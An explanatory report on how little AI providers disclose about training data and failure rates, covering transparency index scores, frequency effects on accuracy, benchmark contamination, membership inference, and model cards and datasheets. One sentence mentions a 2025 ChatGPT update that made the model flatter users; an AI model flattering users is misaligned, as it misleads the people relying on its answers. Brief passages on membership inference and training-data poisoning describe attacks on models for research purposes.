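The indicators had also become harder to satisfy. Of the 100, 9 stayed the same, 55 were new, and 36 were revised, split or merged versions of old ones. In 2024 a company could earn a point with a broad description of what its model could do, such as "text generation". In 2025 it had to list the abilities it had specifically trained the model for. A company that published the same text in both years could therefore have lost points.

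The nine unchanged indicators would allow a fair comparison, but Wan, Klyman and colleagues give examples from them instead of totals. Some examples show a clear loss of disclosure. AI21 Labs reported 1.2 trillion tokens of training data in 2024 but gave no figure in 2025. Amazon had promised to notify customers about new versions of its Titan models and give them time to move. In 2025 it said it does not publicly disclose a versioning protocol for its Nova models, though its hosting service assigns each model a lifecycle stage. Mistral lost its point for open weights because its flagship was now Medium 3, whose parameters it does not release.

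Islam and Zaman applied the same 24 indicators to 41 releases of downloadable models, up to August 2026, to avoid the problem of changing questions. When they compared each release with the one before it in the same family, disclosure about pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge collection of text, fell in 11 of 24 comparisons, rose in 6 and stayed level in 7. DeepSeek's models went from 6 points to 3 over six releases. Meta named the data sources for Llama 1 and gave the share of each, but its later reports have no equivalent breakdown.

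Some of these losses may have occurred because companies reused data they had already documented but didn't say so. Islam and Zaman credited an earlier document only if the new release stated that it still applied. Their audit also excludes closed services, the kind Rosa is most likely to use.

### Models do better on what they have seen often

The best reason to want information about training data is that models often perform better on terms that appear in it more frequently. In *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning*, Razeghi, Logan and colleagues (2022) tested language models trained on the Pile, a public collection of text that anyone could search. They gave the models arithmetic and unit conversion problems, and counted how often the terms in each problem appeared in the Pile. In some cases, accuracy was more than 70 percentage points higher for the most common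 tenth of terms than for the rarest tenth. A model that had fully learned the rules of arithmetic would not show such a gap, because the rules are the same for every number.

*No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data* (Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues, 2024) found a similar pattern for images. The researchers tested 10 versions of CLIP, a model that learns to match pictures with captions, and 24 image generators. The study covered 4,029 concepts, including kinds of fish, dog and aircraft. To count a concept in the training data, the researchers searched the captions for its name and used a separate model to tag the pictures. They counted an example only if the concept appeared in both the caption and the tags, because captions often mention things the picture does not show.

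For CLIP, average accuracy followed a line of this form:

accuracy ≈ a + b × log₁₀(number of training examples)

Suppose b is 8 percentage points. Going from 100 examples to 1,000 adds 8 points, and going from 1,000 to 10,000 adds another 8. Each further gain of 8 points needs ten times as many examples, so rare things stay hard even in a very large dataset.

A concept with many training pictures is also more likely to have some that closely resemble the test pictures, which could explain the pattern by itself. The researchers therefore removed the 50 million training examples most similar to the tests and retrained the model. Frequency still predicted accuracy, and it also did so in an experiment with entirely synthetic data.

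Udandarao and colleagues grouped concepts of similar frequency and averaged the accuracy within each group, which makes the line smoother than the results for individual concepts. A model's accuracy on one breed of dog, for example, could be much higher or lower than the line suggests.

They also found that different web datasets contain the same concepts in broadly similar proportions, so an outsider could use a public dataset as a stand-in for a secret one. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) does this for text. It counts terms in Dolma, a public corpus, because outsiders cannot search the training data of the models it tests. The paper calls this a coarse measure. Rosa could similarly look up dog breeds in a public collection of captions, but she could not tell whether her provider had added a million extra dog photos.

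### Where frequency is too simple

A count of single concepts leaves out how they occur together. Qu and Xie (2025), in *Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models*, measured this with pointwise mutual information:

PMI(A, B) = log [P(A and B) / (P(A) × P(B))]

Suppose 10,000 of a million captions mention a dog and 500 mention an escalator. If the two were unrelated, about five captions would mention both. If only one does, the ratio of actual to expected captions is 0.2, and its natural logarithm, the PMI, is −1.6, which marks an unusual pair. Qu and Xie found that CLIP's accuracy depended on how usual the pair was, and that the effect carried over to larger models built on CLIP, with correlations of 0.70 and 0.62 on two tests of answering questions about pictures.

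A model may still recognise objects in combinations missing from its training data. In *Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks*, Wiedemer, Sharma and colleagues (2025) collected images of such combinations and accurately predicted CLIP's performance on them using only how often each individual object appeared in the training data. A model trained on many images of dogs and many of escalators therefore has a fair chance of recognising a dog on an escalator, even if the unusual pairing lowers its accuracy somewhat.

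Most of this evidence is observational, and common concepts may also be easier for other reasons. Kim, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data*, ran a more controlled test by training small language models from scratch. They measured how well the vocabulary of a training collection matched that of a test:

UCE = −Σ Q(w) × log₂ P(w), summed over all words w in the test

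Q(w) is the word's share of the test and P(w) is its share of the training text. If a test is half "dog" and half "cat", and each word makes up one in eight words of the training text, the UCE is 3 bits. If "cat" makes up only one in 32 and "dog" is unchanged, the UCE rises to 4 bits, which indicates a worse match.

Across ten tests, models trained on better-matching collections scored higher. The collections also differed in quality, so Kim and colleagues next selected documents from a single collection and trained every model on the same amount of text. Accuracy on the seven tests they had selected documents for rose by about 14 percentage points for each bit of improvement. Four other tests showed no such trend. This is good evidence that the choice of data affects performance, at least in small models with no later training. Data chosen to raise a provider's benchmark scores may therefore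 not help a customer with a different task.

In other tasks, frequency seems not to matter. In *Learning the Cue or Learning the Word?* (2026), a model learned to detect metaphorical uses of verbs and was then tested on verbs left out of its task training. It did no better on common verbs than on rare ones. The surrounding sentence may give the model enough clues to detect a metaphor even if it has not seen the verb often.

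### What full access allows

A few organisations publish all their training data. Anyone can download the complete training data for the OLMo family of language models, so researchers can count how often something appears in it. In *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models*, Mozafari, Piryani and Jatowt (2026) did this for 2,000 people, places, organisations, artworks and products. They then repeatedly asked OLMo which of two was more popular and used the answers to build a ranking.

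The larger model's ranking had a correlation of 0.795 with the counts, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. The sample inflated this figure because it included only the rarest and most common names. The correlation was 0.308 within the rare half and 0.509 within the common half. The counts separated common names from rare ones but poorly predicted the order among the rare ones, where a developer would most want a warning.

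Mozafari and colleagues conclude that OLMo's judgments of fame follow its training data more closely than they follow real popularity, measured by Wikipedia page views. Their correlations do not quite establish this, because they compare both OLMo's ranking and the page views with the training-data counts but don't report the correlation between the ranking and the page views. The study also does not test whether OLMo makes more factual mistakes about obscure people, which would matter more to most applications.

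Nobody could start such a study on a closed model. It also takes considerable resources. Building a searchable index of the 7.4 trillion tokens of training data took 16 large computers seven days and required about 100 terabytes of storage.

Training data can also be accessible without being described. Islam and Zaman examined 14 releases that came with training code and enough information to reproduce the data. None met the Index's requirement for reporting the mix of languages, and only three met the one for subject areas. An outsider could work these out from the files, but a developer comparing models would rather read them in a datasheet.

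### Whether disclosure would make behaviour predictable

A developer could not predict what a model would do by reading its training data, because there is too much of it. At about three quarters of a word per token and 250 words a minute, OLMo's training data would take more than 42,000 years to read without a break. She could search the data, but she would need to know what to search for.

After pretraining, developers train a model further on examples of good answers and on feedback, which also changes its behaviour. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) compares an open model, SmolLM3, before and after this stage. Its score rose from 58.4 to 82.8 percent on mathematical reasoning and from 49.6 to 70.5 percent on following instructions. Both versions had the same pretraining data. Developers could disclose the later data too, but even then people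 might not have foreseen the April 2025 update that made ChatGPT flatter users.

The biggest difficulty is converting a count into an error rate. Suppose a provider disclosed that its data had two million pictures of dogs, of which 20,000 were border collies. If b is 8 points, the line from Udandarao and colleagues would predict accuracy 16 points lower for border collies than for dogs in general. But Rosa can find a and b for her service only by measuring its accuracy on many concepts, and those measurements could give her the result for border collies directly. She would also need to allow for how far individual concepts fall from the line.

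The counts would still save her time by helping her choose which 1,000 test photos to label. She would include more of the breeds and settings that were rare in the data, and fewer daylight pictures of Labradors. But if a provider would publish only one thing, error rates for different kinds of photo would help her more than a summary of the training data. The summaries that some laws now require should be judged with this in mind.

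### Why a benchmark score is hard to interpret

Training data also affects the error rates that providers do publish. Many benchmarks, the standard tests used to compare models, are on the public web with their answers and can end up in the training data, which is called contamination. A contaminated model may recall answers instead of working them out.

If a share c of the questions was in the training data, the published score is

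score = c × (accuracy on seen questions) + (1 − c) × (accuracy on new questions)

Suppose a model was trained on 200 of the 1,000 questions in a test. It gets 95 percent of those right and 70 percent of the rest, so its score is 0.2 × 95 + 0.8 × 70, or 75 percent. A competitor that was trained on none of them scores 74 percent. The first model ranks higher, although the second is better on new questions, the kind customers will ask. Readers cannot detect this from the two scores alone.

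Twelve of the 13 companies in the 2025 Index published results on their models' abilities. Two of them, IBM and AI21 Labs, released the code and prompts outsiders would need to repeat the tests. None adequately disclosed the overlap between its training data and its tests, so even IBM lost a point. None of the 41 releases that Islam and Zaman examined adequately disclosed this overlap either.

Some model developers remove test questions from their data or report the overlap for a few benchmarks, but they can still score zero because the Index gives no credit for partial reporting. Someone who has the data can search it for long runs of text that also appear in the test. Kim and colleagues searched their four collections for shared runs of 13 words or word fragments. Such a search can miss a translated or reworded question, so finding no matches doesn't prove that the model never saw the question.

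Rosa can avoid most of the problem by testing with photos she has never put online. But sending them to a service gives the provider a copy, so she should first find out whether it trains on customers' requests. GPT-6 Astra's knowledge cutoff of 30 April 2026 also helps a little, because any benchmark that was public before then could be in the training data.

### Testing whether a text was in the training data

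If a provider keeps its data secret, an outsider can try to infer part of it. Membership inference is the attempt to tell whether a particular text was in a model's training set. The simplest method relies on the fact that training makes the model's own training texts more probable. For a text of n tokens, the tester calculates

loss = −(1/n) × Σ log P(token i, given the tokens before it)

and guesses that the text was in the training set if the loss is below some threshold.

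A text can have a low loss just because it is predictable. A standard copyright notice will have a low loss even if the model never trained on that copy, and an unusual poem may have a high loss even if the model did train on it. Stronger methods therefore compare the model's loss on a text with the loss of reference models that did not train on it. If the poem's loss is much lower than it is for the reference models, the poem was probably in the tested model's training set.

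Early attempts to detect whether a text was in a language model's training data had little success. In *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024) tested several methods on Pythia, a family of models trained on the Pile, where they could check which texts had been used. Most of the methods did little better than chance. A large model is trained on most texts only once or a few times, among billions of others, so each text has little effect on it. Texts outside the training set also share many phrases with texts inside it, which makes the two harder to tell apart.

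Some earlier methods succeeded by detecting a text's date rather than whether it was in the training data. If all the training texts in an experiment date from before 2023 and all the others from after it, a method can tell them apart by recognising newer topics. The same method would fail on two articles from the same week, only one of which was used for training.

Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) tried an approach that needs much more computation in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*. They trained many reference models and studied models with up to a billion parameters. The approach beat chance, which is an AUC of 0.5, but its AUC stayed below 0.7 in realistic conditions. Many verdicts on individual texts also changed from one set of training runs to another.

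A weak test produces mostly false positives when few of the candidates are in the training set. Suppose a photographer's agency checks 10,000 captions, of which 500 were in the data. If the test flags 20 percent of those and 10 percent of the rest, it flags 100 captions correctly and 950 wrongly. Pooling the scores of many texts from one source can reveal a difference too small to see in any single text, but only if the agency has comparable captions that it knows were not in the training data.

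These methods also need the probabilities of the tokens in the text, which Rosa cannot get from GPT-6 Astra or many other services. Sometimes a model reproduces a long, distinctive passage word for word, which is stronger evidence. In 2021, researchers recovered training examples this way, including some that contained personal information. Such a match is hard to explain unless the text was in the training data, but failing to get one is very weak evidence that the text was absent.

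### When the provider does not know either

Providers can disclose only what they know, and some of the records they inherit are wrong. The Data Provenance Initiative, a group of researchers and lawyers, traced the history of more than 1,800 text datasets used to fine-tune language models. Longpre, Mahari and colleagues (2023) report in *The Data Provenance Initiative* that popular hosting sites omitted the licence for more than 70 percent of the datasets. Where the sites did list a licence, it was wrong more than half the time, often because it allowed more than the dataset's creators had intended.

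Licensing errors spread easily when datasets are combined. For example, one person may release a dataset of forum posts for research use only, and another may combine it with five others and upload the result under a licence that permits commercial use. A company that downloads the combined dataset may then report the wrong terms in good faith, and a developer who reads the company's documentation has no way of noticing the error.

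This explains some of the missing information about rights, but not why a company would fail to report how many tokens it used or which languages they were in, since it can determine both. The audit covered public datasets, not data that a company had bought. A provider that licenses articles from a news publisher has a contract naming the publisher, yet IBM was the only company in the 2025 Index to disclose its licensed sources.

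## Why providers leave limits and training data out

Providers have given some reasons for publishing so little, and researchers have inferred others. Most of the providers' stated reasons concern training data. These are much weaker reasons for withholding error rates, because a company can publish how often its model fails to recognise a dog without revealing any training images.

| Possible reason for silence | Explains missing training data | Explains missing failure limits | Evidence that it is a real motive |
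|---|---|---|---|
| Documentation follows the form of an ordinary API manual | Partly | Partly | Inferred |
| Nobody knows every failure | No | Partly | Providers say they lack information on use |
| Nobody kept the records | Partly | No | Practitioners report poor records, mostly at other firms |
| Competitors could copy the method | Yes | Hardly | Providers state it |
| Disclosure invites copyright and privacy claims | Yes | No | Documented at Meta, inferred elsewhere |
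| Attackers could use the details | Partly | Partly | Providers state it |
| Documentation takes time and earns little credit | Yes | Yes | The work is documented, the poor reward mostly inferred |
| Developers share responsibility for the result | No | Yes | The advice to test is documented, the motive inferred |

### Manuals written for ordinary functions

In 2020, Cummaudo and colleagues observed that AI service documentation still followed the traditional pattern of briefly describing endpoints, inputs and responses. That pattern has a place for the maximum file size but not for the miss rate on night photos. Providers also suggested in their marketing that developers did not need to understand how a service could fail or when to avoid it.

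This explanation is inferred from the documents' form, and it fits recent documents less well. Microsoft's transparency notes, Amazon's service cards and the system cards for language models are new kinds of document. Anthropic's two-hundred-page card for Claude Opus 4.7 has little in common with the manual for a file-storage service. Habit may explain what Rosa would have found in 2019, but providers have since created new formats and chosen what to include in them.

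### Failures that nobody has measured

A provider cannot test every photo that customers might send, and it may not know what they use the model for. The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index (Wan et al.) reports that IBM and Writer said they lack information on how, and how much, other companies use their models. A provider that doesn't know that customers scan crumpled receipts has little reason to test its model on them.

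A provider may have a good reason for not publishing a performance figure for an unusual use, but not for a common use or when it already has the figure. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, developers of general-purpose models know how their models performed on internal evaluations but leave much of this information undisclosed. Providers that run their own services can also study the requests they receive, and Anthropic has published findings from a million consumer conversations. Requests don't contain the right answers, so someone would have to label a sample, but the sample may not need to be large. *Gender Shades* used only 1,270 portraits to expose gaps of more than 30 percentage points.

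### Missing records and lack of time

A provider can measure accuracy at any time, but it may be unable to find out where a training picture came from if nobody recorded the source when the picture was collected.

*Aspirations and Practice of Model Documentation* (2022) cites interviews with 45 practitioners at 28 organisations, which identified documentation as one of the biggest challenges in building and deploying machine-learning systems. Even the documentation of public datasets was "never sufficient for model teams to understand the data". One participant, quoted in *Documenting Ethical Considerations in Open Source AI Models* (2024), said that team members "keep track of unwritten details in their heads"; these details are lost when a member leaves.

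Heger and colleagues (2022) asked 14 practitioners at one large technology company to answer questions from a standard datasheet about their own data. They found that documentation there was largely ad hoc, and that the practitioners often had trouble providing the information a newcomer to a dataset would need. The practitioners wanted documentation built into their existing tools and automated where possible.

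These interviews don't reveal what records the largest model providers hold. Some evidence comes from xAI's lawsuit to block a California law that requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. In its *Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026), xAI argued that it would have to "locate, collect, summarize, and disclose" information about the datasets behind every model released since 2022. This suggests that it had no summary ready. But xAI also told the court that it gives employees access only to the datasets they need, which would be hard to do without some kind of list of its datasets.

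At least one company that declined to take part in the 2025 Index said its team was too busy to prepare a report. The seven companies that did prepare one had four weeks, or up to six on request, to answer 100 questions and clear the answers for release. This takes real work from several teams, but it costs little compared with developing a model. IBM estimated that its Granite 3 8B model cost $10 million, including $4 million for data processing.

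Firms may well value an engineer who raises a benchmark score more than one who documents a dataset well, because the score gives the company something to advertise while the documentation mainly helps strangers. However, the interviews are better evidence that documentation is difficult and neglected than that doing it hurts engineers' careers.

### What competitors could learn

In its March 2023 technical report on GPT-4, OpenAI withheld the model's size, hardware, dataset construction and training method, citing competition and the safety implications of large models. The report still included exam results and a discussion of the model's limitations, such as its tendency to invent facts.

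xAI has set out the competitive argument in more detail. It told the court that its trade secrets include where its data comes from, how much it uses and how it cleans the data. A rival that knew the sources could acquire the ones it lacked, and a rival that knew the cleaning methods would learn which data xAI considers most useful. xAI gave the example of legal text. Many developers might use the courts' own websites, but one that also thought of a less obvious source, such as the legal website Justia, could gain an advantage. In a later filing, reported by Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, xAI argued that even a partial account of its sources could tip off rivals.

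How much a rival learns from a disclosure depends on how detailed it is. Hattingh (2026), in *xAI's Trade Secrets Challenge and the Future of AI Transparency*, points out that a company with a new rule for filtering data could say that it filters data without revealing the rule. OpenAI and Anthropic had already published their summaries when he wrote this.

A federal judge refused in March 2026 to suspend the law for xAI. According to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026), he accepted that datasets could in principle be trade secrets, but found that xAI had relied on hypotheticals. The company had not alleged that its own datasets were unique or its cleaning methods distinctive. xAI appealed, and the appeals court had not published a decision by 28 November.

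IBM is the main counterexample. It satisfied all 34 of the Index's indicators on data, computing power and the other resources behind a model, while Midjourney and Mistral satisfied none. Wan and colleagues conclude that a company's own priorities matter more than industry-wide pressures. Even so, IBM may have less to lose than a company that mainly sells access to the most capable model.

Competition may be a good reason to withhold details of training data, but it is a weak reason to withhold information about failures. xAI itself told the court that consumers are "far more interested in evaluating how a model performs" than in technical details of datasets. It pointed to its published tests of political bias and of what its models do when a user asks for a wrong answer. By that reasoning, Rosa's provider should be willing to publish its miss rate for dogs.

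### Copyright and privacy claims

The clearest evidence that a provider deliberately withheld information about its training data comes from a lawsuit that authors brought against Meta over LibGen, an online library of pirated books. Farrell's *Departing from history to share a very personal story* quotes an email from the court filings that listed ways to reduce Meta's legal exposure. One was to search the files for words such as "stolen" and "pirated". Another read, "We would not disclose use of Libgen datasets used to train."

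Meta's AI managers knew that the LibGen books were pirated and feared that using them would weaken the company's position with regulators, according to The Decoder's *Meta's LibGen controversy reveals how desperate AI companies are*. Authors suing Meta alleged that an employee had admitted removing copyright information from the files to conceal infringement, according to Bloomberg Law's *Zuckerberg Approved AI Training on Pirated Books, Filings Say* (2025).

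For other companies, the motive has to be inferred, though the inference is easy. Anthropic settled a single authors' lawsuit for $1.5 billion. Silence also makes it harder to sue, because people may not know their work was used. *Governing Copyright Responsibly in the Era of Generative AI* (2026) cites a British survey in which 22 percent of artists said that someone had used their work to train AI and 63 percent were unsure.

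Every company in the Index except IBM left out even its licensed sources. Fear of lawsuits does not explain this, since a provider has little to fear from naming a publisher it has paid. Contracts may forbid naming the source, but a company that clearly explained such a restriction generally still received the point in the Index. Some companies also admit the legally risky part while leaving out the details. In its statement under the California law, Google acknowledged that it might be training on copyrighted material and consumer information, according to *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026).

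Training data may contain names, addresses and private messages, so providers have good reason not to release it. But privacy is a poor reason not to describe the data, because a provider can disclose that it includes customers' photos without identifying any customer.

### Help for attackers

Anthropic and Google have cited security as a reason to withhold some of the information requested for the Index. The concern is reasonable for some details, such as the sources of training data. Hattingh notes that knowing these sources helps outsiders judge the risk of poisoning, in which someone plants harmful material for a model to learn from. An attacker could use the same information to decide where to plant it.

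For some services, publishing failure limits can also help an attacker. If a moderation provider published the exact phrasings of hate speech that its filter misses, some people would copy them. An overall miss rate for implicit hate speech would help them much less, and a website owner needs that number to decide how many human moderators to hire. It is hard to see what an attacker would gain from knowing the failure limits that affect Rosa's dog search.

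Companies can evidently find a safe level of detail when they want to disclose something. Eight of the 13 companies in the Index, including Anthropic and Google, described how they protect their models against theft. Wan and colleagues think disclosure at this level of detail does little or no harm to security.

### Who has to do the testing

Microsoft tells developers to test its image service on their own photos, and Google told users of its text service not to depend on the scores for accuracy. Both leave developers to find the failures themselves. There is a fair reason for this, since only a developer like Rosa knows what her users photograph and how much a missed dog matters to them.

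But leaving all the testing to developers wastes a lot of work. Suppose 500 of them each label 1,000 test photos at ten seconds a photo. Together they spend about 1,390 hours, much of it on the same common problems, such as darkness and blur. The provider could spend a few hours testing for those problems once, and leave each developer to check what is specific to her application.

Legal risk may help explain why providers leave this information out. Nearly all the companies in the Index published evaluations of what their models can do, but only four tested for risks before release and reported the results at release. Wan and colleagues suggest that good capability scores help sell a model, while reports of risks could increase liability and the likelihood of lawsuits. All 13 companies published their terms of use, which set out how liability is divided and can help a company defend itself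 in court. A provider with these incentives would warn against whole categories of use, as Microsoft does with medical diagnosis, and avoid publishing figures that a customer could use in a lawsuit. This fits what providers publish, but the motive is an inference.

### Why silence should count against a provider

In 1981, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a version of the argument that good providers should disclose even if no law requires it. The argument relies on buyers treating silence as bad news.

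Suppose three image services, Alder, Birch and Cedar, miss 2, 5 and 8 percent of dogs. Buyers would pay $9, $6 and $3 per 10,000 photos if they knew each service's miss rate. They know the three rates but not which service has which, so for any service that hasn't disclosed its rate, they pay the average value of all the services that haven't.

| Silent providers | Price for a silent provider | Who gains by publishing |
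|---|---|---|
| Alder, Birch, Cedar | ($9 + $6 + $3)/3 = $6 | Alder, which can get $9 |
| Birch, Cedar | ($6 + $3)/2 = $4.50 | Birch, which can get $6 |
| Cedar | $3 | Nobody |

Alder publishes its error rate because buyers would otherwise assume it is average and undervalue it. That lowers the average among the providers still silent, so Birch publishes too. Cedar can stay silent, but buyers now know that it is the worst. Economists call this unravelling. If it worked for AI services, Rosa could treat a missing error rate almost as if it were a bad one.

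### Where the argument breaks down

**Buyers cannot easily verify the claims.** Cedar could test its service on bright close-ups and truthfully report that it missed 2 percent of dogs. IBM likewise reported a far lower error rate for darker-skinned women than outside researchers measured, because it counted only high-confidence answers. If buyers cannot tell a hard test from an easy one, they may ignore all published rates and pay every provider $6. Alder then gains nothing from an honest test. Contract terms that discourage independent benchmarking make the claims even harder to verify.

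Disclosure also costs money. Suppose that testing, legal review and the risk of claims add up to $2 per 10,000 photos. Alder still publishes because it keeps $7 after that cost. Birch would keep only $4 if it published, so it stays silent, as Cedar does, and each gets $4.50. Buyers then can't tell whether a silent provider's service is decent or poor. If disclosure cost $5, even Alder would keep only $4 by publishing, so it would stay silent too.

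Some buyers don't notice what is missing. Suppose publishing costs Birch $1 instead, leaving it with $5. If every buyer drew the right conclusion from silence, Birch would publish, because a silent provider would get only $4.50. But if half of them drew no conclusion and went on paying a silent provider $6, the average price for silence would be $5.25, and Birch would keep quiet. A developer like Rosa, who assumes that the big services are much the same, is one of the buyers who make silence more profitable than publishing.

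The argument also depends on each provider knowing its own error rate. If buyers think a provider may never have measured it, they have less reason to take its silence as a sign that the rate is high.

The Index scores roughly fit the idea that attentive buyers lead providers to disclose more. The four companies that sell mainly to businesses scored more than twice as high on average as the seven that serve both businesses and consumers. Wan and colleagues suggest that a business building a product on a model takes on some of the model's risks, and so asks more questions. IBM uses disclosure as a selling point, contrasting its Granite models with others "trained on pirated data". But Amazon, which also sells mainly to businesses, scored slightly below the overall average, and one company declined to take part because it thought such transparency inappropriate for a business-focused firm.

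Noticing what a provider leaves out doesn't always help a buyer. *Unmitigated?* (2026), a study of how large companies respond to AI risks, quotes a report in which Citigroup complained that most model developers don't disclose their training data, which "forces users of generative AI to blindly trust their claims". A customer as large as Citigroup can question a provider privately and make the answers a condition of the contract. Rosa can only take her business elsewhere, which puts little pressure on a provider if the other services good enough for her app leave out the same information.

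## Model cards, datasheets and service cards, and the evidence on their use

A standard form makes it easier to notice what a provider has left out. If every provider of an image service had to report its miss rates under the same heading, Rosa could see which ones had left it blank. In 2018, three groups of researchers proposed such forms: model cards for trained models, datasheets for datasets, and FactSheets for whole AI services. Amazon and Microsoft now publish similar documents. The forms have sections for much of what Rosa needs to know, but providers choose the tests, and the published documents often lack the numbers she would use.

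### Model cards

Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, proposed that a document of one or two pages accompany every released model. It has nine sections:

1. Model details, such as who built the model, when, and how this version differs from earlier ones
2. Intended use, including uses the model is not meant for
3. Factors that may change its performance, such as groups of people, cameras and lighting
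4. Metrics, including the confidence threshold and the margin of error
5. Evaluation data
6. Training data
7. Quantitative analyses, which break the results down by factor
8. Ethical considerations
9. Caveats and recommendations

Mitchell and colleagues want model cards to give results for combinations of factors as well as for each factor separately. In their sample card, for a model that detects smiles, the model's "smiling" labels were wrong much more often for older men than for other groups. Separate figures for men and for older people would have partly hidden this.

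The card also separates the factors that probably matter from those the researchers could test. It lists lighting and camera type as relevant but gives no results for them, because no public set of smile photos recorded either. Readers therefore learn that nobody has checked the model in poor light, which is more useful than an average score with no mention of lighting.

Ideally, a card would describe the training data as fully as the test data. Mitchell and colleagues accept that a company may have to keep some of it secret, for example under a confidentiality agreement. In that case they ask for basic figures on how the data divides between groups and anything else that would help a reader anticipate biases. Rosa's provider could withhold the names of its photo agencies and still disclose that 4 percent of the training pictures show night scenes.

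Their second sample card, for Google's Perspective service, similarly classes the training data as proprietary but lists Wikipedia and the New York Times among the sources of the comments and states that crowd workers labelled them.

The Perspective card compares versions 1 and 5 of the model. Version 1 did badly on sentences containing words such as "gay" and "lesbian", and version 5 did much better, so a card for the first version would have misled users of the fifth. Mitchell and colleagues conclude that each release needs an updated card. The test used only sentences built from templates, which, according to the card, cover a small set of very specific comments. The templates were not designed to reveal the failures on implicit hate speech that Hartmann and colleagues later measured.

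### Datasheets

Electronic components come with datasheets that give their operating characteristics and test results. In *Datasheets for Datasets*, Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues (2018) proposed similar datasheets for the data used to train and test models, with questions in seven groups.

| Group | Examples of what the creators should explain |
|---|---|
| Motivation | Why they made the dataset, and who paid for it |
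| Composition | What it contains, which groups of people appear in it, and what errors it has |
| Collection | How and when they gathered the data, and whether the people in it consented |
| Preprocessing, cleaning and labelling | What they removed or changed, and whether they kept the originals |
| Uses | Which tasks the data is unsuitable for |
| Distribution | The licence, and any restrictions from third parties |
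| Maintenance | Who corrects errors, and how users will hear about new versions |

Gebru and colleagues tested the questions with product teams at two large US technology companies. The teams tended to avoid legal and ethical questions when these were grouped in their own section, so the researchers spread them across the other sections. Lawyers also advised the researchers to stop asking whether a dataset complied with regulations, so they asked for relevant facts instead, such as how the creators had obtained consent. This supports the idea that legal caution keeps some information out of documentation, even when a company is willing to fill in a form.

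Gebru and colleagues point out that a datasheet does not prove what a dataset contains. It also describes only the data. Rosa could learn from one that most of the dogs in the training pictures were large, but she would still have to measure how often the service misses small ones.

### FactSheets

An application may call several models at once. A request to describe a photo could pass through an image model, a language model and a filter, and separate documents on all three would not show how well they work together. Arnold, Bellamy and colleagues at IBM therefore proposed a form for the complete service in *FactSheets* (2018). They modelled it on the supplier's declaration of conformity, in which a manufacturer states that its product meets a standard, often based on its own tests.

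A FactSheet covers the service's purpose, performance, safety, security and lineage (the history of its data and models). Some of the questions address Rosa's concerns. The supplier should explain how the service performs on data unlike its training data, how an outsider could verify the results, and how much performance changed with each update. Any change to the service requires a new FactSheet version. The supplier can add test results but cannot delete old ones, so Rosa could compare the current version with the one she relied on when she built her app.

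The weak point is that a supplier may answer "Proprietary" to a question. In the sample that Arnold and colleagues filled in for an imaginary fingerprint service, the supplier gives that answer when asked how it monitors the service for declining performance. It does warn that the service works less well for children and for people who have done manual labour, and extremely poorly with a different type of sensor. These are useful failure limits, although they lack error rates. But the supplier looked for differences between groups only among its own staff and other office workers in its building, so its finding of no systematic difference is of little use to a factory owner.

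Arnold and colleagues recognised that suppliers might choose test conditions that flatter their products. They wanted the industry to agree on metrics and conditions precise enough for customers to repeat the tests.

### How the forms match Rosa's questions

| What Rosa wants to know | Model card | Datasheet | FactSheet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which labels the service can return | Not specifically | Labels in the training data | Description of the outputs |
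| How often it misses a dog at night or at a distance | Yes | No | Yes, if the supplier tests those conditions |
| What share of high-scoring labels is correct | Yes, if the card reports errors at that threshold | No | If the supplier chooses that measure |
| Where the training images came from | In outline | Yes | List of datasets, with datasheets if they exist |
| Which inputs and uses to avoid | Yes | For the data only | Yes |
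| Which version produced a given answer | Describes one version, without linking it to answers | No | Keeps a history, without linking it to answers |
| Whether she will hear about changes in advance | No | Plans for updating the data | Records changes, without a notice period |
| What else reaches the language model besides her instruction | No | No | Not specifically |

Researchers designed all three forms before chatbots became widespread, which probably explains why none of them has a question about system prompts. A provider could easily add one. Advance notice is harder to add, because the company must decide to promise it before a form can record it.

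### A card for an imaginary service

Suppose an image-labelling service called Elm publishes this card:

| Section | Entry |
|---|---|
| Version | Elm 3.2, released 4 May 2026, available until 4 May 2027 |
| Intended use | Searching and sorting personal photos |
| Unsuitable uses | Security alarms, medical images |
| Test data | 5,000 phone photos of dogs from 12 countries; two people checked each one |
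| Threshold | Counts a dog as found if "dog" scores at least 0.80 |
| Training data | Licensed photos from suppliers that Elm does not name; 4 percent show night scenes |
| Caveat | No tests on black-and-white photos |

Elm also publishes its miss rates by lighting and size. A dog counts as small if its height is less than a fifth of the photo's shorter side. A competitor, Fir, has run the same test. Rosa has looked through a sample of her users' dog photos and worked out what share falls into each category.

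| Type of photo | Photos tested | Elm misses | Fir misses | Share of Rosa's dog photos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daylight, large dog | 2,000 | 3% | 8% | 20% |
| Daylight, small dog | 1,000 | 9% | 11% | 20% |
| Indoors, large dog | 1,000 | 5% | 9% | 20% |
| Indoors, small dog | 500 | 16% | 12% | 10% |
| Night, large dog | 300 | 12% | 13% | 10% |
| Night, small dog | 200 | 41% | 20% | 20% |
| Whole test set | 5,000 | 8.0% | 10.0% | |

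On the overall figures, Rosa would choose Elm. But her users take far more night photos than the test set contains, so she should weight each result by her own mix:

expected miss rate = Σ (share of her photos in a category × miss rate in that category)

For Elm this gives 0.2 × 3 + 0.2 × 9 + 0.2 × 5 + 0.1 × 16 + 0.1 × 12 + 0.2 × 41, or 14.4 percent. For Fir it gives 12.1 percent. Out of 10,000 dog photos, Elm would miss about 1,440 and Fir about 1,210, so with the detailed results she would choose Fir instead.

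The advantage of 2.3 percentage points has a margin of error of about 2 points, mostly because the test included only 200 night photos of small dogs. Rosa knows from the card to label her own night photos of small dogs, and she should send a few hundred of them to both services before she commits to Fir.

### An identifier in every response

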